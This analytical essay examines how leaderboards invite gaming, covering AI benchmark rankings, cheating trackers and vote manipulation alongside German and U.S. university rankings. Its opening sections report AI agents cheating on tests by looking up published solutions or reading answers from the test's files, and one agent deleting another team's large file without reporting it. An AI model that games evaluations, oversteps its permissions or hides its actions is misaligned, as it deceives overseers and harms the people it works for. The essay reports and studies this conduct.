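Tests of ability can reward cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 1,518 attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity tasks. Under ordinary instructions, the average model passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some models looked up published solutions, while others found the answers in the test's own files. A leaderboard of pass rates would have counted these passes as successes, so a separate ranking of cheating could offset the incentive to cheat that such a leaderboard creates.

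The security company Gray Swan launched such a ranking in December 2026 as part of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and records the share of runs in which they cheat. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The tracker has scores for 20 models:

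| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a plausible range from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences near the top mean little. But the gap between the first and last models is far too large to be due to chance.

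OpenAI trailed in Arena's text ranking but led this one. The order changes again on another Gray Swan test, where outsiders hide malicious instructions in material the agent reads, and Google's newest models were among the strongest. If customers start to choose agents by these results, labs will have reasons to compete on more than voters' tastes. The tracker is too new to show whether that is happening.

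Gray Swan keeps its test scenarios private, which makes it harder for labs to train on them. A lab could still build similar scenarios and teach its model to avoid the shortcuts they contain. Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that people and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting cheating. Efroni therefore plants shortcuts in programming tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count of cheating more reliable, but an agent could avoid the planted shortcuts and find others.

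Telling an agent not to cheat can also change its score. In Kouremetis's experiment, the strictest instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more when warned, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's own systems. Customers benefit too if a lab gives the same instructions to the agent they use. A lab that adds the instructions only for the test earns its score with a version customers don't get, as Meta did with Llama 4.

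Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. This is a good reason for another group to repeat the test, though it isn't evidence that OpenAI's good result is wrong.

Labs can already choose among several rankings of conduct, just as business schools choose among rankings of quality. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* includes an "Alignment Index" unrelated to Arena's. EuroSafeAI's index gives equal weight to four scores based on European law and the group's own tests. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) ranks 24 models on their behaviour in 904 scenarios covering matters such as honesty and manipulation. A lab that says it leads "the alignment index" could mean any of these, so a customer should ask which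 one.

*Pressure Reveals Character* also found a general factor behind many of the behaviours it measured: models that did well on one tended to do well on others. If this holds elsewhere, alignment rankings will often agree, and labs will have fewer flattering results to pick from. But the shared factor might partly reflect ability, since a more capable model may be better at working out which answers score well. A researcher could check this by comparing models with similar scores on ability tests. If their alignment scores still differed in the same way across several rankings, ability would be unlikely to explain the differences.

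## Publishing separate scores instead of one rank

A publisher can also reduce the pressure from its own ranking by changing how it presents the results. Instead of printing one strict order, it can:

- give a score for each quality and leave out the total;
- let readers decide how much each quality counts;
- sort competitors into a few tiers;
- print the range of places each competitor could hold, given the margin of error;
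- declare a tie when two scores are very close.

Publishing separate scores and letting readers set the weights help when people disagree about what matters. If the differences between competitors are too small to trust, it helps to report tiers, ranges or ties.

### The judgement inside one order

Suppose model A scores 90 out of 100 for pleasing users and 60 for accuracy, while model B scores 75 and 80. A publisher gives pleasing users a weight of $w$ and accuracy the remaining $1-w$. Model A comes first if

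$$90w + 60(1-w) > 75w + 80(1-w)$$

This simplifies to $35w > 20$, so A leads only if pleasing users counts for more than about 57% of the total. B leads by 77.5 to 75 with equal weights, but A leads by 78 to 77 if pleasing users counts for 60%. Two publishers with identical test results could therefore put different models first. More testing wouldn't settle the matter, because they disagree about what users need.

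Some comparisons need no weights. If model C scores 70 on both qualities, B is better than C whatever the reader cares about. These cases become rarer as the number of qualities grows. If the qualities were unrelated, the chance of one of two models being better on all $k$ of them would be $2^{1-k}$, which is one in two for two qualities and one in 256 for nine. In practice, models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so clear cases are more common than that. But a reader comparing two strong models will usually have to decide which qualities matter more.

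Ranked organizations can also see from the weights where spending could raise their scores. A quarter of a British university's score in the Complete University Guide depends on its spending choices, according to Wonkhe's *Understanding the 2026 league tables*.

### German universities without an overall rank

Since 1998, the Centre for Higher Education (CHE), a German research organization, has published a university ranking with no overall order. It compares departments in the same subject and places each in a top, middle or bottom group on each criterion. Horstschräer's *University Rankings in Action?* (2011) studied how the ranking affected applications to Germany's 34 medical schools.

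The study followed 4,535 applicants from 2003 to 2008, all with the best possible school grade, so they could apply wherever they liked. Horstschräer compared each school with itself before and after CHE updated its groups in 2006, and adjusted for how far away each applicant lived. The table shows how a school's group changed the odds that an applicant would choose it:

| Quality | Top group instead of middle | Bottom group instead of middle |
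|---|---|---|
| Students' satisfaction | +36% | −20% |
| Students per professor | no clear effect | −30% |
| Hospital beds per student | no clear effect | −20% |
| Research reputation | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Professors' recommendations | no clear effect | no clear effect |

Applicants did care about research, but they probably already knew which schools were good at it. They used the ranking mostly to avoid schools with poor results in other areas. The effects were moderate. Being in the bottom group for students per professor put applicants off a school about as much as being 20 kilometres farther from their home.

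Only between two and ten schools entered or left a given group, so these estimates depend on few changes. Horstschräer also checked whether the 2006 groups seemed to affect applications in 2005, before anyone could have seen them. The groups for hospital beds did seem to, with an apparent 27% fall in applications for the bottom group, so something other than the ranking may explain the result for beds. The results for satisfaction and students per professor passed this check.

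In a combined ranking, a medical school could make up for crowded classes with famous research. CHE's groups made the crowding visible, and applicants reacted to it. Horstschräer inferred from their reaction that separate scores could give leading research schools a reason to improve their teaching as well, but the study did not measure whether any school hired more professors or changed its courses.

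The evidence about universities' behaviour is anecdotal. Witten/Herdecke University reported in *CHE Ranking 2024* (2024) that students had rated its library above average for the first time, after criticism in the 2021 edition. The university may have improved the library because of the ranking or for other reasons. Lessenich (2014), in *Contra*, described a poster at the University of Jena with the message that the coming CHE survey was a deadly serious matter, and such a poster might raise the ratings without improving the teaching.

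Many academics objected to the CHE ranking even though it gave no total score. In June 2012 the German Sociological Association (DGS) advised sociology departments to stop supplying data, and 70% of them joined the boycott, according to DGS's *Verbesserungen am CHE-Ranking nicht überzeugend* (2015). Jena's sociologists had started the protest after CHE rated their own department among the best. In *Boycott! German Sociologists Refuse to Participate in Academic Ranking*, Dörre, Lessenich and Singe complained about "league tables" and about a system that produces winners and losers. CHE had published no overall order or winner, so people apparently read its three groups as a ranking anyway.

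Dörre and colleagues also wrote that university managers and officials treated the results as an important point of reference. A poor result could therefore affect a department's budget, as a poor U.S. News rank could, although they gave no example of this. The boycott suggests that German departments did not think they had to take part, perhaps less because of CHE's format than because German universities are mostly public and charge little or no tuition. DGS's *Stellungnahme CHE Ranking 2024* (2024) reports that sociology returned to the ranking in 2024 and that Lessenich was on the advisory board that oversaw the preparations.

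### U-Multirank and the ranges of 2010

U-Multirank extended CHE's approach to universities around the world. Van Vught and Ziegele (2011) reported on its design and feasibility to the European Commission in *Design and Testing the Feasibility of a Multidimensional Global University Ranking*. The European Union then helped pay for the ranking, which graded universities on many separate indicators and let readers choose which indicators to compare. HEPI, a British think tank, counted it among the four main international rankings in *International university rankings* (2016).

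U-Multirank's own publisher turned its scores back into lists. It offered six ready-made rankings, according to *U-Multirank*, a guide from the library of IYTE, a Turkish university. The research ranking put Rockefeller University first for citation rate, followed by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and London Business School. A new ranking needs attention, and a list with a leader is easier for the press to report than a table that each reader has to assemble.

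In 2010 the U.S. National Research Council, which advises the government, published ranges instead of single ranks for more than 5,000 doctoral programmes in 62 fields. It calculated each programme's rank hundreds of times with slightly different data and weights, then published the range that contained the middle 90% of the results. It did this once with weights based on what professors said mattered, and once with weights inferred from how they rated actual programmes. A department could be between 5th and 20th by one method and between 12th and 30th by the other. Research, student support and diversity each had a separate range.

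These ranges made the uncertainty hard to overlook, but anyone who wanted a single list could average the two ends of each range, and a department could advertise only the better end. The Council has not repeated the assessment. If departments hardly reacted to it, that may be because they had no next edition to prepare for.

We therefore still don't know whether universities behave differently under separate scores or ranges than under a single rank. The best evidence, from the German medical schools, concerns applicants rather than universities.

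### Pressure at the edge of a tier

The argument for tiers is strongest where scores are close together, because tiers avoid suggesting a precision that the data don't have. The European Association for International Education (EAIE, 2024) points out that scores get closer together further down a university ranking.

Tiers remove the pressure to compete over small differences within a group and concentrate it at the boundaries. Suppose schools' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, with boundaries at 33 and 67, and each school could gain five points by turning away unusual applicants. In a strict order, every school except the leader could move up a few places by doing so. With three tiers, only schools within five points below a boundary would benefit. These are one school in ten, and they would have more reason to turn those applicants away than they would in a strict order.

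The American evidence fits this. The access school near a tier boundary was tempted to abandon its purpose, and colleges lost applications at the page break after 50th place. In the German data, falling into the bottom group for students per professor lowered a medical school's odds of attracting top applicants by almost a third, even if its ratio had barely changed.

For student satisfaction, CHE put a department in the top or bottom group only if the whole margin of error around its average rating was above or below the average for the subject. This protects departments from bad luck, but it also means that a department expecting a bad result would do better if fewer students answered. Suppose a department's average rating is 0.3 points worse than the subject average, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point. With 100 replies, the margin of error is about 0.2 points,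 and the department is in the bottom group. With 25 replies, the margin is about 0.4 points, and the department moves up to the middle group. A publisher can prevent this by requiring a minimum number of replies.

### How few votes decide first place

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to use ranges and ties for AI models. The researchers searched 57,477 votes from Arena's early years for the smallest number whose removal would change the leader. Two votes, or 0.003%, were enough to make two versions of GPT-4 swap places. In both votes, the second-placed version had lost to a model ranked below 40th. A separate search found three votes whose removal would make the models in fifth and sixth place swap.

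The researchers searched for the most influential votes, so removing a different two might not change the leader. Arena's votes can still be useful, but its choice of leader is fragile when two models are almost equally popular, because a few votes can decide which comes first. In basketball, removing 17 of 109,892 games also changed the top team. Changing the top model on MT-bench, a test with 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%.

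Claims that allow for the margin of error are harder to overturn. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, examined seven sets of comparisons, including the same Arena votes. They counted how many votes they had to remove, add or reverse to put one competitor above another, and how many to put it so far above that the two margins of error no longer overlapped. The second required 13 times as many changes on average, though some of the rankings could still change with fewer than 5% of the votes.

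Arena prints a range of places for each model, but a headline will probably mention only the rank. If Arena brought ties back, it would have to decide how close two scores must be. The two Google models that led in November 2026 were seven points apart. If each score had a margin of four points, the margins would overlap, and a simple rule would declare a tie. But the margin on the difference between the scores would be only

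$$\sqrt{4^2 + 4^2} \approx 5.7 \text{ points}$$

which is less than seven, so voters probably did like the first model slightly more.

Margins of error shrink as votes accumulate, so a rule based only on statistical error would eventually separate models that users can hardly tell apart. Arena could instead treat any gap below, say, 20 points as a tie, since a 20-point lead means winning only about 53 of 100 contests. Choosing the threshold would require judgement, but the choice would be public. It would also create a new boundary, and a lab 20 points behind the leader would have a strong reason to gain one more.

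### Topics on Arena and weights set by the reader

Arena already publishes separate rankings by type of request, such as coding or creative writing, and these can differ greatly from the overall ranking. Jung and colleagues sorted 135,634 Arena votes from 2025 by topic and found that none of the eight Claude models ranked in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. A company that wanted a model for spreadsheets and looked only at the overall ranking would have missed them.

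However, a ranking by topic shows whose answers people preferred on that topic, which doesn't separate pleasing users from being accurate. Jung and colleagues used two AI models to check the answers in 2,143 mathematics contests. When only one of the two answers was correct, voters chose it 74% of the time. The model minimax-m1 ranked first in mathematics by votes but fourth by correct answers. To show the trade-off between models A and B in the example above, Arena would have to publish a separate measure of accuracy next to the votes.

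Narrow topics also leave few votes for each model. Jung and colleagues divided the votes among 53 models and 400 topics, which left each model with an average of about 13 votes per topic. A win rate based on 13 votes has a margin of error of about 27 percentage points. When they grouped the topics into 53 broader ones, each model had an average of about 97 votes per topic, and the margin was still about 10 points. More detailed rankings therefore need either many more votes or wider error ranges.

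They built a tool that lets readers set their own priorities. A user selects topics, doubles the weight of important ones and immediately sees a new ranking. Ten people with experience of AI models used it for a task such as choosing a chatbot for an online shop. Some found that their favourite model did worse than expected on the topics they needed. One ignored a model's 100% win rate after noticing how few votes it was based on. Several read the underlying requests and removed topics that turned out to be irrelevant.

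This shows that people can use such a tool sensibly when a researcher asks them to, but not that they would do so unprompted. College applicants ignored differences in rank that they would have had to work out for themselves. If most visitors keep the default weights, labs will compete on the default ranking. Jung and colleagues also warn that users may choose weights that reflect narrow aims or their organization's biases. The study did not examine how labs would react.

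A publisher could weaken the default's influence by showing no order until the visitor chooses at least one priority. Some visitors would leave for a simpler website, which may be why publishers rarely do this.

### Combined indexes

Some publishers instead combine many tests into one number. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis calculates an Intelligence Index from nine tests in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Each category counts for 25% of the index, and each test for between 5% and 15%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* calls the index a more useful synthesis for comparing language models "than any other metric in existence today". The company also publishes the separate results and all the weights, so readers can recalculate the total.

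A total score can hide large differences between categories. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* lists Mistral Large 4 with a total of 26.0, but its category scores were 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general ability, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science, so a law firm and a physics laboratory should not draw the same conclusion from the total.

The weights contain judgements like the one in the 57% example. One test of factual knowledge contributes two scores to the index, weighted 10% for answering correctly and 5% for not making things up. If a new version of a model has a rate of invented answers six points higher but answers three points more of the questions correctly, its index stays the same, though a hospital might much prefer the earlier model.

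A weighted average also lets a lab concentrate on a few tests. A model four points behind the leader could catch up by gaining 27 points on a single test that counts for 15%. Users would benefit if the gain came from improving the model's ability, but not if it came from training the model on the test questions.

### How many tests a lab would have to train on

In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) examined how the method of combining tests affects this kind of gaming. They used social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into a decision. They treated each test as a voter who ranks the models, and training on a test's questions as bribing that voter. They then counted how many tests a developer would have to train on to put a given model first.

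They compared four methods:

- the average score;
- the median score, which is the middle one when a model's scores are in order;
- the average win rate, which is the share of rival models that a model matches or beats on each test, averaged over all tests;
- pairwise majority, in which the winner must match or beat every rival on at least half of the tests.

To see why the method matters, suppose 22 models take ten tests. One model is first on every test with 75 points, another is always second, and the developer's model is always third with 70. Training on a test's questions raises the developer's score on that test to 100. If models are ranked by average score, the developer has to make up 50 points in total and gains 30 per test, so training on two tests is enough to take first place.

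Under average win rate, the size of the jump doesn't matter. The developer's model starts two places behind the leader on each of ten tests, for a total gap of 20 places. Training on one test moves the model up two places and the leader down one, which narrows the gap by three. The developer therefore needs to train on seven tests to pass the leader.

The researchers made the same calculation for two real collections of tests. One was MMLU, with 57 subjects and results for 22 models. The other was BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 reasoning tasks and results for 4,507 models. The table gives the number of tests that the typical (median) model would need:

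| Method | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Average win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

The average win rate is clearly the hardest ranking method to rig for a typical model. But a mediocre model that suddenly came first would attract suspicion, so the models already near the top matter more. On MMLU, three of the 22 models could come first by average score after training on five subjects or fewer, compared with one by average win rate, which must be the existing leader because it needs no training. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 44 models could do so by average score, 22 by average win rate and 15 by pairwise majority. The method that is hardest to rig for a typical model may therefore not be the hardest to rig for a strong one.

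Gordienko and colleagues made the developer's task easier than it really is by assuming that training on a test would give a perfect score and never harm the model elsewhere. They proved that, under the average win rate, finding the set of tests that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. That difficulty offers little practical protection, because the researchers could find the set for both real collections.

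Each method also has a drawback. A model's win rate depends on which other models are in the table, so adding or removing a rival can change the order of the rest. HELM, a Stanford project that evaluates language models, switched from win rates to average scores in 2025 partly for this reason. Huang, Shen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Perlitz and colleagues, which found that a developer can raise a model's win rate by entering many slightly weaker copies of it. This is a serious weakness when a lab can have several models in one table. Pairwise majority avoids this problem but can produce a circular result, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Neither real collection had a circle at the top.

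Every method of combining scores depends on a judgement about what matters. A total based on 22 tasks is harder for a lab to game than one based on 13, but it still won't measure anything the tasks leave out.

### Whether every category becomes another prize

One objection to separate scores is that each one gives organizations another thing to win. The University of Giessen's *Rankings* page lists ten "top areas" for its biology department in the 2024 CHE ranking, from laboratory work to excursions. An AI lab could similarly list the Arena topics where it does well. Some of these wins would be due to luck, as some are when several publishers rank the same competitors.

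Separate scores can also reward specialization more than a combined score does. If a lab gains ten points on one of ten tests, its average rises by only one point. On a separate list for that test, the lab gets credit for all ten. This is good for users who need that ability, but a lab might neglect qualities that have no list.

The objection is strongest when the publisher names a winner in every category. The German applicants seldom favored a school for being in the top group but often avoided one in the bottom group, which suggests a different way to present the scores. A publisher could report only whether a model meets a minimum standard for each quality, such as inventing fewer than 5% of its answers. Labs that met the standard would have no higher place to pursue. Those just below it would feel strong pressure to correct a serious fault, much as schools near a tier boundary feel pressure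 to move up. The publisher would have to set the standard carefully, because a lab might stop improving once it had passed.

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index could help show how much a total score influences labs. If labs are trying to raise their total, they should improve faster on tests that count for 15% of it than on tests that count for 5%. That pattern alone would be weak evidence, since Artificial Analysis may give more weight to tests that customers also care about. A change in the weights would be better evidence. If the company cut a test's weight from 15% to 5% without changing the questions, and labs then improved more slowly on it while demand for that skill stayed the same, the weight had probably been influencing their work.

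## Changing the ranking's rules and checking its data

A publisher that keeps a single rank can still make it harder to game by checking the data behind it or changing its rules. U.S. News did both over three decades, partly because law schools refused to cooperate. Arena has rewritten many of its rules since early 2025, and researchers have proposed more drastic changes.

### Comparing two reports of the same number

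Law schools report their students' test scores to both U.S. News and their accreditor, the American Bar Association. The magazine once compared the two sets of figures and named 29 schools that had reported higher scores to it than to the accreditor. The next year it named 13.

The number fell by more than half, and the check took few resources. But a school could pass it either by correcting the figure it sent to the magazine or by inflating the one it sent to the accreditor. Villanova and Illinois gave false scores to the accreditor too, so comparing the two reports would not have exposed them.

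A stronger check uses a source that the school doesn't control. The Law School Admission Council, which runs the LSAT and knows every applicant's score, began certifying schools' figures for their new students in 2012, the same year the accreditor fined Illinois $250,000. Certification makes it hard to invent a median, but a school can still legally leave people out of it.

### Part-time students and jobs that count

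U.S. News ended one of those legal tactics in 2009, when it began to include part-time students' scores and grades. George Washington University's law school, which had a large evening programme, fell from 20th to 28th that year and returned to 20th a year later.

In the earlier example of 200 new students, moving the 40 with the lowest scores into a part-time programme raised the school's median by one point. Under the 2009 rule, the school could gain that point only by turning those 40 away or by admitting them a year later as transfer students, whose scores still didn't count. The new rule made the median more accurate, but it gave schools a reason to shrink their evening classes, which people with daytime jobs depend on.

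U.S. News revised its rules on employment more than once. In 2013 it began to give full credit only for full-time jobs that lasted at least a year and required a law degree or made use of one. Bartending jobs and six-week research posts lost most of their value in the ranking. By then several schools, including George Washington, Emory and Virginia, were paying for year-long positions for dozens of their graduates, which still counted. The magazine later reduced the credit for any job that a school paid for.

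This last change was meant to correct inflated employment figures, but it also penalized Yale for funding fellowships for graduates going into low-paid work at public-interest organizations. Yale gave this as one of its reasons for leaving the ranking.

### Refusing to take part

For a long time, refusing to send data to U.S. News hurt only the school that refused. U.S. News ranked it anyway and filled the gaps with estimates that were usually less favorable than the real figures, so a school that refused on principle would lose places to schools that complied.

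Yale Law School withdrew from the ranking on 16 November 2022, after coming first every year since 1990. Harvard followed the same day, and more than 40 schools eventually joined them. Yale's dean, Heather Gerken, objected that the formula discouraged need-based aid. Withdrawing was less risky for Yale than for a school in 60th place. Leaving with so many other leading schools also reduced the risk, because few readers would have believed a table in which they all fell on the basis of poor estimates.

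U.S. News kept ranking every school, but it now relied on its reputation surveys and on figures that the accreditor publishes. In May 2023 it introduced a new formula:

| Part of the score | Before | From 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation among academics | 25% | 12.5% |
| Reputation among lawyers and judges | 15% | 12.5% |
| Admission test scores | 11.25% | 5% |
| Undergraduate grades | 8.75% | 4% |
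| Acceptance rate | 1% | 1% |
| Jobs at graduation | 4% | none |
| Jobs ten months after graduation | 14% | 33% |
| Passing the bar exam | 3% | 25% |
| Graduates' debt | 5% | none |
| Spending per student | 10% | none |
| Students per teacher, and the library | 3% | 7% |

The magazine's formula no longer counts spending, so spending more doesn't by itself raise a school's rank. The magazine also restored full credit for long-term, full-time legal jobs that schools fund. Test scores now count for much less. With every component on the same scale, a one-point gain in test scores used to count as much as a 0.8-point gain in employment ten months after graduation, and it now counts as much as a 0.15-point gain.

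High LSAT scores still help a school indirectly, because students who do well on the test tend to pass the bar exam more often. Under the new weights, a school can improve its rank by raising its pass rate, either by teaching better or by dismissing weak students before they take the exam. In 2024 U.S. News began averaging two years of job and exam results, which halves the immediate effect of an unusual year but makes it last for two rankings.

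The boycott shows that schools acting together can get a publisher to change its formula. It is hard to tell from public data whether scholarships then moved back towards students in need, because the accreditor publishes the size of each school's grants but not whether the school gave them for need or for test scores. A researcher with schools' own records would still have to allow for the Supreme Court's June 2023 decision against race-conscious admissions, which changed how schools chose students within weeks of the new formula.

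### What Arena changed after the audit

In April 2025, before *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared, Arena said in a statement reproduced by Willison that it was updating its policies to prevent a repeat of the confusion over Llama 4. A lab that wants a score on launch day, before the model's full release, must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it has retested it.

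*The Leaderboard Illusion* made five recommendations. The table compares them with the policy that Arena had in October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*:

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in October 2026 | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every tested variant's score permanently | Arena gives test results to the lab privately, and the lab may withdraw a variant | No |
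| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Labs may test several, "subject to our system's constraints" | No |
| Retire equal shares of closed, open-weight and open-source models | No shares, only examples of why Arena might retire a model | No |
| Choose contests to reduce uncertainty in the scores | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments | Partly |
| List all retired models | A public list of models retired from contests | Yes |

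This compares written rules, and Arena's practice may be better or worse. Arena never promised to adopt all five. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* stated that all providers may test several variants, as LMArena had promised in its reply to the audit. A small lab can now learn about this option from the rules, but a large lab can still use it far more often.

The change in how Arena chooses contests is hard to judge. As late as April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) listed extra contests for new and leading models as an example of a permitted adjustment. The October version dropped the example but still allows adjustments for "overall user experience", which could cover those extra contests. Both versions guarantee that at least 20% of contests involve only public models, so up to 80% could include an unreleased model.

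In September 2025 Arena introduced the label it had promised for provisional scores, "preliminary". The label applies to any model that a lab tested anonymously, though Arena had promised it only for cases where the lab tested more than ten. Arena had also promised to require 2,000 new votes, but its policy requires only that there be enough, without giving a number.

A label warns readers about a lucky score, but the luck fades only as new votes arrive. Arena could remove the excess at once by discarding the votes from private testing. It is able to restrict which votes count towards a score. According to its changelog, in July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four lists using only votes from 1 July onwards. If Arena discarded test votes, labs could still choose the variant that voters really prefer, but its score would no longer include the luck from testing.

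Since July 2025 Arena has also given less weight to each vote in pairings that appear often. If a model meets one opponent 900 times and another 100 times, and Arena counts the two pairings equally, the 1,000 votes give a result only as precise as 360 evenly divided votes would. Arena acknowledged that its margins of error grew. The correction keeps frequent pairings from dominating a score, but a lab still gets just as much extra data from them.

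Like the magazine's check on test scores, other changes are meant to find bad data. Arena limits how often the most repeated prompts count, which removes about 10% of votes. It also discards votes from people whose voting patterns look statistically abnormal. That filter should catch someone who votes at random, but a careful attacker could imitate an ordinary voter most of the time.

### Making labs rank their own models

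Hays and colleagues propose a rule that would remove most of the reward for entering copies of a model, without limiting entries. Under Arena's current method, each copy gives a lab another chance to come first. If ten labs each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one lab enters five copies instead, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%.

To see how much this matters on Arena, they simulated votes, treating its published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true qualities. A single copy moved some models up by seven places or more. The gains were largest on lists with fewer than 30 votes per pair, such as coding, and smaller on the main text list. Models at the very top or bottom gained little, because fewer rivals had scores close to theirs.

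Their proposed method, called You-Rank-We-Rank, has four steps:

1. Each lab lists its own entries from best to worst.
2. The website estimates every entry's score from the votes, as it does now.
3. It gives each entry the lowest score found among that entry and all those the lab listed ahead of it.
4. It ranks all the labs' entries together by these corrected scores.

If $\hat R_1, \hat R_2, \dots$ are the estimated scores in the order the lab chose, the corrected score of the entry in position $k$ is

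$$\check R_k = \min(\hat R_1, \hat R_2, \dots, \hat R_k)$$

Suppose a lab lists three models, and votes give them 1,050, 1,040 and 1,060 points. The first two keep their scores, but the third drops to 1,040 because the lab had said it was no better than the second.

Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 1,069 and 1,052. Under this rule, the lab has to name one copy first without knowing which will score higher by luck. If the first-named copy scores 1,069, that is the lab's best score. If it scores 1,052, the other copy's score drops to 1,052. Either way, the lab's best score is the same as if it had submitted only the first-named copy, so the rule discourages copying.

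| Method | Best score if the first-named copy gets 1,069 | Best score if it gets 1,052 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry only | 1,069 | 1,052 | 1,060.5 |
| Two copies, Arena's current method | 1,069 | 1,069 | 1,069 |
| Two copies, You-Rank-We-Rank | 1,069 | 1,052 | 1,060.5 |
| Two copies, averaging scores that contradict the lab's order | 1,069 | 1,060.5 | 1,064.75 |

The last row shows why the method uses the lowest score instead of an average. Organizers of the machine learning conference ICML have tried a similar idea in which researchers rank their own papers. A correction like theirs in effect averages the scores that contradict a researcher's order. Averaging works for a fixed set of papers, but here entering a copy would still gain about four points on average.

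Arena would not need to detect copies, which is useful because a lab could disguise one by changing it slightly.

### The guarantee and its limits

Hays and colleagues prove that labs can gain almost nothing from copies under this method. With enough models and enough votes per pair, the most a lab can expect to gain by departing from one entry per distinct model falls below any chosen amount, however small. This holds whatever order the labs submit, even a wrong one. The guarantee is only approximate because each copy is also a new opponent for the other models, which slightly changes their scores.

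The proof assumes that voters follow the Bradley-Terry model, that every pair of models gets the same number of votes, and that differences in quality stay within a fixed limit. A lab wants the top model on various lists, such as a list of all models or one of only cheap models. In the simulations, average gains from copying fell to about zero, though a few models still rose by up to two places.

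The new method also made the simulated rankings more accurate, because a lab's ordering of its models adds information about them. The rankings stayed more accurate even when labs ordered some pairs wrongly, until the number of wrong pairs was roughly as large as the number of models.

A lab might deliberately submit a false order. Suppose its best model is closed and cannot lead the main list, while its second-best has open weights and could lead the list of open models. If the lab reports the true order and the closed model scores low by chance, the correction lowers the open model's score too, so the lab would do better to rank the open model first. Hays and colleagues suggest applying the correction separately within each list. A lab that enters each model once would then do best by reporting the true order, but two models could appear in opposite orders on different lists.

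Labs may also not know which of their models is better. In another version, the website follows a lab's order only when the models' margins of error overlap. With enough votes, the margins separate and a mistaken order no longer affects the ranking. A lab could also use private testing to find the right order, as long as the website uses new votes for the public score.

Timing is the most serious problem for a live website. The proof assumes that labs submit all their entries together, but Arena adds models almost every day. A lab could enter one copy, see it score 1,052, and then enter another and name it first. If the second copy scored 1,069, the lab would keep the 1,069 points. Hays and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Withdrawals would create a similar one, since a lab could remove an unlucky first-named copy so that its low score no longer limited the others' scores. You-Rank-We-Rank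 would therefore probably need a ban on retracting scores, which Arena has not adopted.

A lab can also raise one model's rank by adding copies of another. Using recorded Arena votes, Fleisig and colleagues added ten copies of whichever model most improved a given competitor's rank. Most competitors gained between one and seven places, but one rose from 19th to 4th. A lab using this tactic wouldn't care how its copies ranked, so lowering their scores would not deter it. The large gains are consistent with the proof because real votes are unevenly divided among pairs of models and don't fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

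### Training every model before the test

You-Rank-We-Rank deals with luck, not with labs that train their models for a particular ranking. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) examines that problem for fixed tests. In the paper's theory, a model's score depends on its general ability and on how much the lab trained it for the test. Labs pay for this training and are rewarded only for their rank.

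Chen and colleagues ask whether labs would ever settle on fixed amounts of training that none of them wanted to change. They prove that this can happen only if nobody trains for the test at all, in which case the ranking is correct. It requires that for every place $r$ below first,

$$\text{cost of overtaking the model above} \ge R_{r-1} - R_r$$

where $R_r$ is the reward for place $r$.

Suppose first place is worth 10 and second place 4, and lab B can overtake lab A's better model by spending 2 on training. B gains 6 for a cost of 2, so it trains. A then trains enough to retake first place. B now gains nothing from its spending, so it may as well stop. A can then save money by stopping too, which returns both labs to the start and gives B a reason to train again. If overtaking cost 8, B would never begin, because the cost would exceed the gain of 6.

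The race is most likely where scores are close together or one place is worth much more than the next. It would weaken if rewards declined steadily from place to place, but the publisher doesn't control what customers and investors pay for. The publisher can make it harder to overtake a competitor. The proposed method is tune-before-test, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025. The organizer trains every model on the same material from the test's subject before scoring it. Each further round of this training helps less than the last, so a lab that has prepared its model in advance keeps little of its advantage.

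Chen and colleagues tried this with five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. They used size as a stand-in for ability. When the models had no common training, 18 extra training steps (144 examples) were enough for one model to overtake the next. After the organizer gave every model 3,000 steps of common training, overtaking required at least 384,668 extra steps.

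The second number is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted curves to training runs of up to 3,000 steps and extended them more than a hundredfold, so the exact figure means little. The direction is more reliable because the measured gains were already levelling off. Much less common training might be enough. If a better place in the ranking were worth 1,000 steps of training to a lab, the researchers estimate that about four steps of common training would deter it in the hardest case, although this estimate relies on the same curves.

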